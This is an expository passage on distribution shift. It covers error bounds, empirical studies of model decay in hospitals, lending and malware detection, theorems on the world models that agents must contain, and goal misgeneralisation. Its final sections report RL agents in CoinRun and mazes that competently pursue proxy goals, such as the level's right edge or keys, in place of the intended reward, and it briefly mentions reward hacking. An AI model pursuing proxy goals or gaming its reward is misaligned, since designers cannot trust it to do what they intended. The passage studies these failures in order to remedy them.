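A small example shows how a large divergence can cause failure. Inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, and each classifier is a threshold that outputs 1 below some value and 0 above it. The correct label is 0 between 0.85 and 0.95 and 1 everywhere else. Source inputs are spread evenly over the whole range, but target inputs all lie above 0.95. The best threshold for the source is 0.85, which is wrong on 5% of source inputs and on every target input. A threshold of 1 is right on every target input and wrong on 10% of source inputs, so the joint error is 0.10. The bound adds the source error of 0.05, half the divergence, which is 0.95, and the joint error, for a total of 1.10. An error rate can't exceed 1, so the bound rightly gives no guarantee for a classifier that fails on every target input.

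The other failure can occur even when the source and target inputs look almost the same. In an example from Redko and colleagues, source inputs lie at the odd multiples of a tiny step and all have label 0, while target inputs lie at the even multiples and all have label 1. Covariate shift holds because no input has different labels in the source and target. The divergence is tiny because no threshold separates the two sets well. Yet a classifier that is perfect on the source is wrong on nearly all of the target.

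This does not contradict the sensor calculation, in which covariate shift did determine the error. Both sensor readings were common in training, whereas the even multiples never occurred. Inferring the labels of new inputs from those of nearby old ones requires the further assumption that labels rarely change between neighbouring inputs. A robot that has crossed the bridge at 3°C and 5°C and now has to cross at 4°C relies on the same assumption. It is reasonable there, but would be dangerous between 1°C and −1°C.

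A common remedy for covariate shift is to reweight the training data so that source examples resembling the target inputs count for more. This works in the first threshold example because it moves the threshold to 1. But Ben David and colleagues also constructed pairs of tasks that one can't distinguish using the available data, where reweighting greatly helps on one task and severely hurts on the other.

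Unlabelled target inputs are still useful because they can show which mistakes will matter. Suppose three points lie in a row, the outer two with label 1 and the middle one with label 0. A classifier with a single straight boundary must get at least one of them wrong. If the target contains only the middle point and one outer point, a sample of its inputs, unlike more source data, shows which outer point the classifier can get wrong without increasing its target error.

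### Measuring decay over time

Theory does not give the size of the error on a given task, so the remaining evidence comes from testing old models on later data. These studies usually measure *discrimination*, which is how well the model ranks cases, and *calibration*, which is how well its predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. The usual measure of discrimination is the AUC (or AUROC), the probability that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. An AUC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect.

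The AUC and calibration respond differently to shifts. Pure label shift leaves the AUC unchanged, because the scores within each outcome group keep their distribution, but it spoils calibration, as in the example of pneumonia in January. Under pure covariate shift, a probability that was correct for a given input remains correct, but the AUC can change. In the sensor example it falls from 0.80 to 0.73. A fall in the AUC therefore doesn't prove that the relation between inputs and outcomes has changed, and that relation can also change while the AUC stays steady.

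Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022), in *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, tried to measure decay across many tasks. They paired four types of model with 32 datasets covering weather in Basel, waiting times at four hospital facilities, flight delays at 15 airports and the prices of 11 stocks. In each of 20,000 simulated deployments, they trained a model on one year of data ending on a random date and tested it on a random later date. They divided its later error by its error at training time to see how the error changed with the model's age. They reported degradation in 91% of the 128 pairs.

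The decay was often sudden. On one dataset, a neural network stayed accurate for a year before its error rose sharply, while a linear model stayed accurate throughout. In other cases the typical error stayed low but the spread of errors widened, so the problem would not have been visible in an average.

The 91% figure is weak evidence about deployed models in general. The paper gives no criterion for counting a pair as degraded, so the figure could include many small increases in error. The deployments were simulated, every task was to predict a quantity, and 26 of the 32 datasets covered flight delays or stock prices.

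Vela and colleagues also conclude that ageing is a separate phenomenon, which changes in the data can trigger but not fully explain. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025), a review of how medical models degrade, instead attributes ageing to shifts in the data. The review's view is more plausible, because a fixed model has the same expected error whenever the joint distribution of inputs and outcomes is the same. The experiments do show that a harmful shift may not be visible in a plot of the outcome, and that the same shift can ruin one model without harming another. Other shifts were harmless. One model of patient traffic kept nearly the same error for several years while traffic drifted downwards, and a weather model did so through large seasonal changes.

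Comparing a model's results in different years can mislead, since some years are harder to predict than others. *Drift Happens* (2026) tested image classifiers on Yearbook, a collection of school portraits spanning more than a century. With an early training cutoff, one large vision transformer scored 91.0% on its own period and 70.7% on later ones. With a later cutoff, a convolutional network scored 85.9% on its own period and 91.4% on later ones, presumably because the later photographs were easier to classify. *Adversarial Drift-Aware Predictive Transfer* (2026), a study of models that predict suicide attempts, avoids this problem by comparing old and new models on the same test year. It defines ageing as the share of AUC that the older model loses relative to a model trained in the test year.

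Rahman and Tabassum (2026) provide a similar comparison for lending in *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift*. Using a dataset of 1.35 million loans, they trained a model on loans issued before 2010 and tested it on each year's loans from 2010 to 2018. Its mean AUC was 0.608, about 8% lower than the 0.661 of a model retrained every year on the previous three years' loans. Its mean calibration error was 0.035, compared with 0.025 for the retrained model. Adjusting the old model's probabilities every year reduced its calibration error to 0.026 but left its AUC at 0.608, because such an adjustment does not improve the ranking of borrowers.

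Age may not account for the whole gap in AUC. The paper does not give the number of loans issued before 2010, so the retrained models may have been trained on more data. The study also assumes that each year's defaults are known by the end of that year, which makes yearly retraining look easier than it would be for a real lender.

### Clinical prediction models

Hospital records provide some of the best recent evidence on how quickly models decay, and the rate varies widely. *Machine Learning-Driven Prediction of Intensive Care Units Mortality and Length of Stay* (2026) trained models on single years of Hong Kong data, from 2008 to 2017, and tested them all on 2018 data. The 2008 model had an AUROC of 0.852, only 3% lower than the 2017 model's 0.878. The 2013 model had the highest AUROC, 0.881.

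Other models did much worse. In *AI Gone Astray*, Yang, Karstens and colleagues (2022) built replicas of commercial models for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Over a decade of records, one replica's AUC fell from 0.729 to 0.525, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing.

More often, the model still ranks cases well, but its predicted probabilities become inaccurate. *Algorithmovigilance in AI-Based Oral-Health Surveillance* (2026) applied an unchanged 2016 model of severe tooth loss to US health surveys up to 2024. Its AUC fell only from 0.864 to 0.850, but the ratio of observed to predicted cases fell from 1.01 to 0.79. A health service relying on the model would have planned for about 27% too many cases. Covariate shift alone would not cause this error if the model's probabilities had been right for every type of person, so the relation between the inputs and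 tooth loss, or the way the survey recorded them, had probably changed.

*Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* (2026) reports an even sharper contrast. The researchers trained a model on data from 2016 and 2017 to predict which emergency patients would need admission, then ran it unchanged on records from 2018 to 2023. The AUROC rose from 0.860 to an average of 0.875, but the average daily error in the number of beds rose from 0.04 to 7.42, with the worst results between 2020 and 2022. The 0.04 figure understates the model's error because it comes from the training data, but an error of seven beds a day matters to a hospital regardless of the AUROC.

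Recalibrating a model does not always restore its accuracy. *Emerging algorithmic bias* (2025) followed three models of surgical risk from 2014 to 2023, and all three became less accurate and less well calibrated. Repeated recalibration stabilised the calibration of the mortality and pneumonia models but did not restore their accuracy. Six recalibrations restored both accuracy and calibration in the readmission model.

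### Changed inputs or a changed relation

*Episode- and Hospital-Level Modeling of Pan-Resistant Healthcare-Associated Infections (2020–2024)*, a 2025 study, reports a model of drug-resistant infections whose AUROC was 0.924 in cross-validation on 2020–2023 data but 0.586 on 2024 data. The share of resistant cases fell from 75.7% to 37.6% over the same period, but this drop alone cannot explain the lower AUROC, because label shift leaves the AUROC unchanged. Only three of the inputs had shifted strongly. Either the characteristics of resistant and non-resistant cases had changed, or the cross-validation score was too optimistic to begin with. The 2024 data include only 60 cases, which is too few to tell which explanation is right.

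Calibration can also fail with no visible change in the inputs. *Prediction of moderate-to-severe postoperative thirst in general anesthesia patients* (2026) tested its model on 152 later patients and found no significant difference in the six inputs or in how often severe thirst occurred. The AUC was still 0.88, but the predicted risks were too high on average and too extreme (the calibration slope was 0.58 and should be 1). The relation between the inputs and thirst may have changed, but overfitting to the original patients would produce the same pattern, and 152 patients are too few to rule out moderate shifts in the inputs.

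In hospitals, a single cause can both shift a model's inputs and change their relation to outcomes. *Prediction of Survival Outcomes under Clinical Presence Shift* (2025) examines changes in when staff record information about patients and what they record. Suppose doctors used to order a blood test only for patients who looked very ill, and the hospital then introduces it for everyone. The patients and their diseases are the same, but the recorded inputs have changed, and having a test result no longer indicates danger.

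An average can also hide which groups are most affected. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) describes a method that separates shifts in inputs from shifts in outcomes and looks for subgroups with a large loss of performance. When a model for predicting health insurance coverage moved between US states, the loss was large among unemployed people, which makes sense because US insurance often comes with a job. When a readmission model moved from an academic hospital to one serving poorer patients, the loss was large among patients with many emergency visits.

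An unchanged model gets worse much faster when people are trying to defeat it. In *Counteracting Concept Drift by Learning with Future Malware Predictions* (2024), malware detectors trained on data from July and early August caught only 60–75% of malicious files in some October weeks, while detectors trained on September data caught over 95%. The decline was not steady, since the older detectors caught more than 80% in a test week at the end of November.

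## What an agent must know to handle new goals and new rules

Testing an old model on later data shows how badly it performs after a change, but not what knowledge would have helped. Recent theorems identify some of this knowledge for agents. However an agent was trained, it can do well across a wide enough range of goals or rules only if its policy contains certain facts about the environment.

Suppose the delivery robot's owner announces a new price per step each morning, and the robot always picks the better route for that price. If the bridge's success rate is 0.95, the robot switches from the long route to the bridge once the price passes 0.167. Someone who doesn't know the success rate could find it by announcing different prices and noting where the robot switches. The success rate equals the break-even rate at that price, which is 1 − 0.3 × 0.167 = 0.95. If the robot sometimes picks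 a route worth up to 1 less than the better one, the switching price may be off by up to 0.167, and the estimated success rate by up to 0.05. The policy of a robot that handles every price well therefore encodes the success rate, even if nobody programmed it in.

### New goals in an unchanged environment

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove a much more general version of this in *General agents contain world models*. Their environment has finitely many states and at least two actions, every state is reachable from every other, and the transition probabilities never change. The agent observes the full state and never chooses at random. Each goal is a sequence of sub-goals, such as "get to the bridge, then arrive on the far side with the next move", or a choice between several such sequences. The *depth* n of a goal is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence. The agent has a *failure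 rate* of at most δ if, for every goal up to depth n, its probability of success is at least (1 − δ) times the highest possible.

The policy of such an agent determines an estimate P̂ of every transition probability P, with an error of at most

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

To see how the proof works, let P be the probability that a crossing succeeds, and suppose the robot can meet its goal in two ways. It can flash its lamp and then succeed on at most k of 25 crossings, or sound its horn and then succeed on more than k. The robot can't influence how often crossings succeed, so it should pick the more likely alternative. Its first action shows which one it picked, so the 25 crossings don't have to be run. The horn is usually the better choice when k is low, and the lamp is the only sensible choice when k = 25. An optimal robot switches from horn to lamp when k reaches the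 median number of successes, which is close to 25P, so dividing that k by 25 gives an estimate of P.

Each crossing uses two sub-goals, one for the attempt and one for the outcome, and the opening signal adds one more, so this goal has depth 51. If P = 0.5, the error is at most √(0.5/50) = 0.10 for δ = 0 and √(0.5/25) = 0.14 for δ = 0.5. The true error is smaller here. A robot with δ = 0.5 may pick the less likely alternative as long as it is at least half as likely as the other, so it can switch anywhere from k = 11 to k = 14, which gives estimates between 0.44 and 0.56.

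For any δ below 1, the error shrinks toward zero as n grows. An agent that often fails at very long tasks must therefore still contain an accurate model, provided it always achieves at least some fixed, nonzero fraction of the best possible success rate.

Rare events are an exception in practice. Suppose each crossing has a 1% chance of tipping the parcel into the river. For n = 51 and δ = 0, the bound allows an error of 0.02, twice the probability itself. An optimal robot would answer every question about 25 crossings as if parcels never fell, because "no parcel falls" is the more likely alternative, at 78%. Good general performance therefore doesn't show that an agent has learned how likely a rare accident is.

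The result does not apply to purely *myopic* agents, which pursue only goals that the next state settles. Richens and colleagues prove that even an optimal myopic policy puts no limits on any transition probability. A myopic agent must know which action is most likely to produce the desired result, but not how likely that is. If a whole trip counts as one move and only arrival matters, the robot should take the long route whether the bridge succeeds with probability 0.95 or 0.5. The proof uses an environment in which all actions have the same effects. Every choice is then optimal whatever the probabilities are, so the choices carry no information about them. The robot with a daily step penalty also makes a single choice, but it has to weigh the penalty against a chance of failure. The theorem's goals involve no penalties, and repeated attempts serve the same purpose.

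Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of their procedure on random environments with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents had learned from random walks of 500 to 10,000 steps. At depth 50, the mean error of the recovered probabilities was 0.157 for the shortest walks and 0.034 for the longest. All the agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee did not cover them, but low average regret was enough for the procedure to work. The experiment is good evidence that the procedure can recover a model from behaviour alone. But these agents had built an explicit model from their data and planned with it, so the experiment is no evidence that agents trained without an explicit model acquire one.

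### Changes of rules that someone announces

*Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) keeps the goal fixed and changes the environment. The agent knows what has changed but can't practise under the new conditions. In the paper's example, a doctor moves to a ward where all the patients have received a particular treatment. The doctor can't experiment with random decisions on these patients, so he or she must already know how the treatment affects their diseases and how the diseases produce symptoms.

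This kind of knowledge is a *causal model*. It consists of a graph of which variables directly influence which, and the probability of each variable's values given its direct causes. A causal model predicts how a system behaves when left alone, as correlations do, and also how it responds to an *intervention*, in which someone changes a variable from outside.

The theorem makes several assumptions:

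- The agent makes one decision, which does not affect the variables that determine its payoff. Diagnosis and prediction fit this description, but steering a robot step by step does not.
- The payoff function is known, and the best decision depends on how the variables are distributed.
- The agent does well under every intervention that fixes a variable or remaps its values, and under every random mixture of such interventions.

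If the agent's decisions are optimal in all these cases, they determine the complete causal model of everything that influences the payoff, including variables the agent never observes. If its regret is small but not zero, its decisions determine an approximate model. The errors in this model grow in proportion to the regret, and weak causal links may be missing.

The proof again relies on finding the point where a decision flips. Suppose the bridge has a drain, and the floor is wet on 10% of trips when the drain is open and on 40% when it is blocked. Crossing is worth 11.6 on a dry floor and 0 on a wet one, and the long route is worth 6. The robot should cross in both cases, so its choice does not reveal whether it knows what the drain does. Now suppose the owner announces a probability h that someone has hosed down the floor, which always leaves it wet. With the drain open, crossing is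 worth 11.6 × 0.9 × (1 − h), which stays above 6 until h reaches 43%. With the drain blocked, the limit is only 14%. One can calculate the 10% and the 40% from these two switching points, and the difference between them shows that the drain affects the floor. Richens and Everitt apply this step first to the direct causes of the payoff, then to the causes of those causes, until they have the whole graph.

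The result holds for "almost all" environments. The exceptions require finely tuned numbers, as when a variable changes the spread of the payoff but not its average. In simulations of 1,000 random environments with two hidden yes-or-no variables, the recovered models became more accurate as the agents' regret fell.

Richens and Everitt also prove the converse. Anyone with a sufficiently accurate causal model can work out low-regret decisions for any such intervention and for any payoff that depends on the same variables.

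### Why new rules demand more knowledge than new goals

The converse means that the knowledge needed for new rules also covers new goals. Richens and colleagues compare the two theorems and show that the knowledge needed for new goals does not always cover new rules. An agent can handle new goals if it knows how likely each next state is after each action. But when two parts of the state change in the same time step, these probabilities usually don't determine which causes the other.

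The wet floor and the moisture reading are such a pair. A robot that knows how often each combination of floor and reading occurs can plan for any goal as long as nobody interferes with either one. Suppose the owner then announces that a technician will wipe the sensor dry before every trip. If the floor causes the reading, wiping the sensor won't dry the floor, and the robot should ignore the reading. If the reading instead controls a machine that washes the floor, wiping the sensor will keep the floor dry, and the robot should cross. The original probabilities are compatible with both cases, so a robot that plans perfectly for every goal could still make the wrong choice after the owner's change.

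Predictors face the same problem. Richens and Everitt point out that a classifier can stay reliable under both covariate shift and label shift only if its training data show whether the inputs cause the outcomes or the reverse. Data from a single situation generally can't show this without further assumptions, though unlabelled inputs from the new situation sometimes can.

The gap between goals and rules is smaller than the example may suggest, because an agent's own actions are interventions, and their recorded effects already contain some causal information. Richens and colleagues leave open exactly how much an agent must know to handle new goals. It also seems possible to remove the causal theorem's restriction to decisions that don't affect the environment. Yamin and colleagues report that Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025) have extended the theorem to sequences of actions that influence the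 payoff through the environment.

### Changes that nobody announces

Usually nobody tells a robot that its environment has changed, for example that a bridge has rotted. Besides control equivalence, which concerns environments that can share one policy, Yamin and colleagues study environments that require different actions in the same place. The agent then has to work out from its own experience which environment it is in.

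Suppose crossing the bridge succeeds with probability either 0.95 or 0.5, and the bridge looks the same in both cases. A robot without memory has to cross with the same probability b in both. If the bridge is sound, each trip by the long route forgoes 5, so the average loss is 5(1 − b). If the bridge is rotten, each crossing forgoes 4, so the average loss is 4b. The larger of the two losses is smallest when they are equal, which happens at b = 5/9. A robot without memory therefore can't guarantee an average loss below 20/9, or about 2.2, per delivery.

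The general theorem concerns two environments that share some state, such as the fork between the two routes. Every near-optimal policy must reach this state within T steps with probability at least ρ. No action may be good there in both environments, and in each of them every good action must beat every bad one by at least a gap g. A discount factor γ reduces the weight of a reward by the same proportion for each step of delay. If an agent's regret is below

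½ · ρ · γᵀ · g

in both environments, the contents of its memory on reaching the shared state must have different probability distributions in the two.

Regret this low is possible only if, in each environment, the agent picks a bad action at the shared state less than half the time. No action is good in both environments, so the agent must choose differently in each. Its choices depend only on its memory and its goal, and the goal is the same, so its memory must differ.

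For the robot, ρ and γᵀ are both 1 and the smaller gap is 4, so the threshold is 2. The memoryless robot's 2.2 is above the threshold, as the theorem requires. The two numbers differ because the theorem uses the gap of 4 for both environments, although the gap is 5 when the bridge is sound.

If the robot remembers the result of one earlier crossing, it can lower its worst-case loss to about 1.5 by taking the long route after a failure and taking the bridge with probability 0.74 after a success. On the first delivery it has nothing to remember, so no memory design can bring the loss below 2.2.

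Yamin and colleagues built a small simulated world to test this. A corridor leads to a fork, and in some episodes the "up" and "down" controls are swapped. The agent knows which end it should reach but not whether the controls are swapped. A network without memory succeeded in only 19% of episodes, compared with the 50% it could have achieved by always guessing, because it often dithered at the fork until time ran out. Networks with some form of memory succeeded in 75% to 88%. The researchers then trained a simple classifier to tell from each network's internal activity whether the controls were swapped. When the agents first reached the fork, the classifier did no better than chance. After they had tried one arm and come back, it was right 97% to 100% of the time for the networks with memory, but still at chance for the one without.

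An agent can distinguish two environments without having a model of either. Yamin and colleagues prove separately that if an agent's memory is good enough to predict its chances of achieving a suitable set of one-step test goals, someone can approximately reconstruct the local transition probabilities from that memory. In the fork world, a decoder reading one network's memory mispredicted the next position at the fork 17% of the time, compared with 46% for always guessing the most common next position.

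### Encoding knowledge, using it and learning it

These theorems all concern what a competent agent's policy or memory must contain, but they don't show that the agent uses this content as a model. A table listing the right first action for every possible goal would satisfy the theorem about goals, and one could extract transition probabilities from it, though it does no planning. Richens and colleagues warn that they prove only that the policy contains the model. Their result is nevertheless more substantial than the "good regulator theorem" of Conant and Ashby (1970), which people often cite for the claim that every good controller must model the system it controls. That theorem shows only that the best controller follows a fixed rule, which could be to do the same thing in every state.

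The theorems also do not provide a training method. Rewarding an agent across many environments encourages it to learn a causal model, but as Richens and Everitt note, it cannot learn one that its training data do not determine. Having the necessary information does not guarantee success either. In the fork world, a network with memory succeeded in only 78% of episodes even when it also received information about whether the controls were swapped, while a simpler network with the same information succeeded every time.

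The results are most useful to a maintainer for ruling things out. If nothing in the robot's training shows what the drain does, and nobody builds that knowledge in, there is no reason to trust the robot when the owner announces that the drain is blocked. Richens and colleagues go further and conclude that their theorem removes a key motivation for training agents without an explicit model. That does not quite follow, because trial and error may still be the easier way to acquire the knowledge, and the theorem applies equally to agents that acquire it that way.

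The theorem about goals also assumes that the transition probabilities stay the same. If the bridge rots and the robot doesn't notice, it still switches routes at a step penalty of 0.167, so the extracted success rate is still 0.95. Richens and colleagues show that the same procedure recovers an agent's own model, whether or not that model is true, if the agent acts almost optimally according to it. A maintainer could then compare the success rate implied by the robot's choices with recent crossings and see that the robot is relying on an outdated figure. So far, researchers have tried the procedure only in small simulated worlds.

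Two further assumptions, full observation and a policy without randomness, now seem less important. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both and requires competence only at simpler goals that offer two alternative sequences. Allowing random choices raises the bound on the error, from 0.10 to about 0.18 for 25 crossings with P = 0.5 and δ = 0. The result also requires δ to be below one half. This limit is needed because a robot that tossed a coin between lamp and horn would succeed half the time, which is always at least half the best possible probability, but its choices would contain no information about the bridge.

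### Partial world models

The hardest assumption to meet is uniform competence, which requires the same limit on failure to hold for every goal or intervention in a very large family. Most agents need much less. If the owner only ever sets the penalty per step to 0.1 or 1, the robot has to take the long route when the penalty is low and the bridge when it is high. These choices are correct for any bridge success rate between 0.7 and 0.97, so the robot only needs to know that the rate is in that range.

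Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, argue that uniform competence is unattainable. They prove that an imperfect agent that chooses its actions from the current state and goal alone will exceed any given failure rate below 1 on some goal, possibly a very deep one. Small losses compound over long sequences. An agent that does 1% worse than the best possible at each sub-goal retains 37% of the best success probability after 100 sub-goals and less than 1% after 500. The proof does not cover agents that remember their progress through a goal, but those are unlikely to be uniformly good at very deep goals either.

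Their alternative is to certify one transition at a time. They construct goals whose best success probability depends only on the transition in question, and check whether the agent's failure rate on these goals is at most δ, which must be below one half. If it is, the agent's choices determine that transition's probability with an error of at most

1 / (2(n + 1)(1 − 2δ)) + δP(1 − P) / (1 − 2δ)

For small δ and moderate n, this bound is much tighter. In their experiments with goals of depth 100, it came to 0.67 percentage points, compared with 5.31 from the earlier bound. But with δ = 0.2 and P = 0.5, it never falls below 0.083, no matter how deep the goals are, whereas the earlier bound keeps shrinking.

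In a maze of 625 cells, Lu and colleagues placed a key and a door at certified transitions, and the agent reliably fetched the key and opened the door. In a similar task with a pen and paper at transitions that had failed certification, it often got stuck in loops. The check requires the true transition probability, or a good estimate of it, from a simulator or logged data, which is its main drawback. It can therefore confirm that the agent has learned a known probability correctly, but can't discover an unknown one. Behaviour on goals that the agent handles badly is even less informative, since Lu and colleagues prove that one can always construct a false model of the environment in which the same behaviour would look competent.

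In *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues, 2026), an action is an *affordance* in a given state if it reliably has its intended result there. Picking up a block is an affordance when the gripper is next to the block, but not when it is across the room. Some of an agent's basic skills work whatever the task. For example, a robot arm can pick up an uncovered red block whether its job is to build a tower or to clear the table. The paper proves that an agent that can carry out such skills on instruction must contain a predictive model of those actions, though not of the rest of the world.

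Planning with a partial model can even work better than planning with a full one. In simulated table-top tasks, Khetarpal and colleagues used a large language model both to select the affordances and to predict their results. With this partial model, the planner considered fewer actions at each step and earned higher rewards than with a full model. But in a block-stacking test with a limited search budget, wrong affordances made the planner fail badly even though it had a perfect simulator. The delivery robot would have the same problem if a third road opened and its planner considered only the two old routes.

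## Checking that the intended goal survives a change

An agent can have an accurate model of its environment and still use it to pursue the wrong goal. For example, when conditions change, it may avoid obstacles and plan sensible routes, but to the wrong place. This competent pursuit of the wrong goal in situations unlike those in training is called *goal misgeneralisation*. It needs a different remedy from a failure of capability, in which the agent gets stuck or acts erratically. More practice at avoiding obstacles would make the agent more reliable at reaching the wrong place, but wouldn't correct its goal.

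### CoinRun

The standard example comes from CoinRun, a simple platform video game. The agent starts on the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which gives a reward of 10 and is the only source of reward. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on randomly generated levels that always had the coin at the far right, next to a wall. They then tested the agents on levels with the coin in random places. The agents still got past the enemies and obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the right-hand end.

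The agents might have been heading for the wall rather than simply moving right, so the researchers tested this by making the end wall permeable. All 114 times an agent reached the wall, it passed through and kept going right. These agents also have a second component, the critic, which estimates future reward and guides the training of the policy. The critic's estimates were highest just in front of the wall, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to them. The policy and the critic had therefore learned different *proxies*, or substitutes, for the intended goal.

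A proxy can also be an object rather than a place. In a maze game, agents earned rewards by opening chests, and opening each chest used up a key. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was useful. In test mazes with twice as many keys as chests, the agents still went out of their way to collect all the keys before opening the last chests.

Langosco and colleagues also define goal misgeneralisation formally. An agent misgeneralises its goal if it earns little reward in the new situation, yet its behaviour is easier to explain as the pursuit of some reward than as a fixed routine with no goal. In a small grid world, they calculated a probability of 0.9999 that a misgeneralising policy was goal-directed, compared with 0.07 for a policy that had memorised one path and then got lost. The calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments, so in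 practice researchers have to devise tests like the permeable wall.

### Goals that always coincide in training

In another of these experiments, agents learned to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze. When then given a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, they chose the gem 89% of the time. Whether this was a mistake depends on what the designer wanted. In the training mazes, any course of action earns the same reward whether the goal is to reach the yellow object or to reach the line. Training depends only on reward, so it would produce the same policy whichever goal the designer had in mind, and more training in the same mazes would not help.

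The network and the training method then determine which of the two goals the agent learns. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn proxies that depend on simpler features than the intended goal, or that give more frequent feedback, as keys do.

The CoinRun reward was correct, but the agents scored poorly on it once the coin had moved. This problem is different from a badly written reward, which can let an agent score well while doing something its designer dislikes.

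The delivery robot can have the same problem. Suppose it has to hand its parcels to a clerk who always sat at the same desk and wore a yellow vest during training. The robot earns its 20 whether it has learned to look for the clerk, the desk or the vest.

The obvious remedy is to include training situations that separate the goal from its proxies. In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly improved the results. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the experiment and found that spreading the coins over the rightmost 20% of each level was enough for agents to find coins anywhere. Varying other features does not have this effect, since the original CoinRun levels already differed in nearly everything except the coin's position. The amount of variety needed also differs between tasks. In a maze where agents learned to find cheese in the top right corner,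 Langosco and colleagues gradually widened the area where the cheese could appear, and the agents kept relying on location until the area was quite large.

### Minimax regret

Training that maximises average reward may not teach the intended goal if situations that distinguish it from other goals are rare. Suppose that on 1% of training trips the clerk stands at a side door, which is as far away as the desk, and the robot can see this. A robot that always goes to the desk earns 11 on ordinary trips but −8 on these, because it loses reward for its steps and delivers nothing. Its average is 10.81, compared with 11 for a robot that always finds the clerk. Training that stops within 2% of the best possible average could produce either robot.

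Regret on the 1% of trips is much larger, at 11 − (−8) = 19. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) propose minimax regret training, which minimizes a policy's largest regret in any situation instead of maximizing its average reward as standard training does. One can picture an adversary choosing the training situations. It keeps placing the clerk at the side door, and the robot has a regret of 19 on every trip until it learns to check where the clerk is.

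The adversary has to maximise regret rather than minimise earnings. If it minimised earnings, it could close both the bridge and the long route. Every policy would then do badly, so the robot would learn nothing about the clerk.

Two theorems compare these objectives and account for real training falling short of the optimum by some amount ε. Rewards are scaled so that their total lies between 0 and 1.

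- **Average reward.** If the share of training situations that separate the goals is at most ε, some policy that training would accept pursues the proxy perfectly after deployment. Its loss there exceeds βC, where β is the share of separating situations in deployment and C is a lower limit on what pursuing the proxy can cost in each of them.
- **Minimax regret.** Every policy that training would accept is within ε of the best possible reward after deployment, however common the separating situations become.

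The proof of the second result starts from a policy that is optimal in every situation and so has no regret. Such a policy exists if the agent can observe which situation it is in. A policy within ε of this one has a regret of at most ε in every situation, and so in any mixture of them. If the agent can't observe something important, as when the robot has no moisture sensor, even the best policy has some regret and the guarantee weakens accordingly.

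The guarantee also assumes a perfect adversary, and practical ones are less reliable. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested them in three grid worlds where a mouse looks for cheese or opens chests. They varied the share of separating levels in the training distribution from 0.001% to 10%, with 0% and 100% for comparison. Agents trained with domain randomisation, which is ordinary training on levels drawn from this distribution, misgeneralised until the share reached 1% in one world and about 10% in the other two.

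The regret-based methods store levels on which the current policy seems to have high regret, and train the policy on them. In the world where the cheese is usually in a corner, the policy learned the intended goal under all of these methods when 1% of levels were separating levels. The best combination was exactly calculated regret with ACCEL, a method that also makes small edits to stored levels. It succeeded in all three worlds at every share of separating levels above zero, down to one in 100,000.

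Calculating exact regret requires knowing the highest possible reward in each level, which is usually unavailable. In practice, the best result the agent has achieved on that level so far is used instead. In the world with keys and chests, agents seldom achieved a good result in levels that separated the goals, so their estimated regret there was small. ACCEL with this estimate did worse than ordinary training. An adversary also can't use situations it never encounters, so when no training level separated the goals, ACCEL succeeded only if its edits could create such levels.

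The approach assumes that the reward is correct in these unusual situations. If a parcel counts as delivered when a sensor under the old desk detects it, training the robot with the clerk moved elsewhere will teach it to keep using the desk.

### Goals that persist from earlier training

Developers often train a model in stages with different goals, and an earlier goal can then act as a proxy. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) studied this in small mazes. Each agent learned to reach an object of a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross. Many agents then trained for just as long on a different object. The researchers tested 298 agents on all 276 pairs of 24 objects, with 100 episodes per pair, and recorded which object the agent reached first.

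The agents' choices were consistent. For each agent, the researchers used three quarters of the pairs to fit a score for every object. These scores predicted the preferred object in 89.7% of the remaining pairs, excluding near-ties. Training did not require this consistency, since it had rewarded each agent for only one object at a time.

The preferences also reflected the agent's whole training history. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds. If the two goals shared a feature, the agent came to value that feature more and learned less about the new feature. After training on a red diamond and then a red cross, an agent valued crosses much less than one trained on the red cross alone.

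To explain these patterns, Brown and Young built a model called *latent policy gradients*, which simulates training with 10 numbers in place of the network's 4.8 million weights. Let φ mark an object's colour and shape, and let w hold the 10 numbers. The object's value is v = φ·Sw, where the matrix S sets how quickly the agent learns about each feature and how far learning about one feature affects others. The agent reaches a lone object with probability 1/(1 + e⁻ᵛ). Simulated training raises this probability, but a bonus for less certain choices, with weight τ, stops v from growing beyond 1/τ. When training on an object without distractors is complete, w has changed to

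w + Sᵀφ · (1/τ − v) / ‖Sᵀφ‖²

The fitted τ was about 0.7, so v ends up near 1.4. Suppose that the agent learns about all features equally fast, that they don't affect one another, and that all values start at zero. Training on a red diamond gives "red" and "diamond" 0.7 each. A red cross is already worth 0.7 because it is red, and training on it raises its value to 1.4 by adding 0.35 each to "red" and "cross". The final values are 1.05 for red, 0.7 for diamond and 0.35 for cross. Offered a blue diamond and a blue cross, this agent would tend to choose the diamond, although its latest training rewarded only a cross. If the training order were reversed, it would tend to choose the cross. If the first object had been a blue diamond, which shares no feature with a red cross, all four features would end at 0.7 in either order. The real agents also showed strong order effects only when their goals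 shared a feature.

The fitted model, which uses only an agent's training history, predicted the preferred object in 87.7% of clear cases. Its accuracy was 79.0% on a stricter measure that ignores episodes in which the agent reached neither object. On the first measure, a version that used only the last training stage scored 77.3%, and one that used both stages but ignored their order scored 87.1%. Earlier goals therefore improve prediction a great deal, but their order adds little on average.

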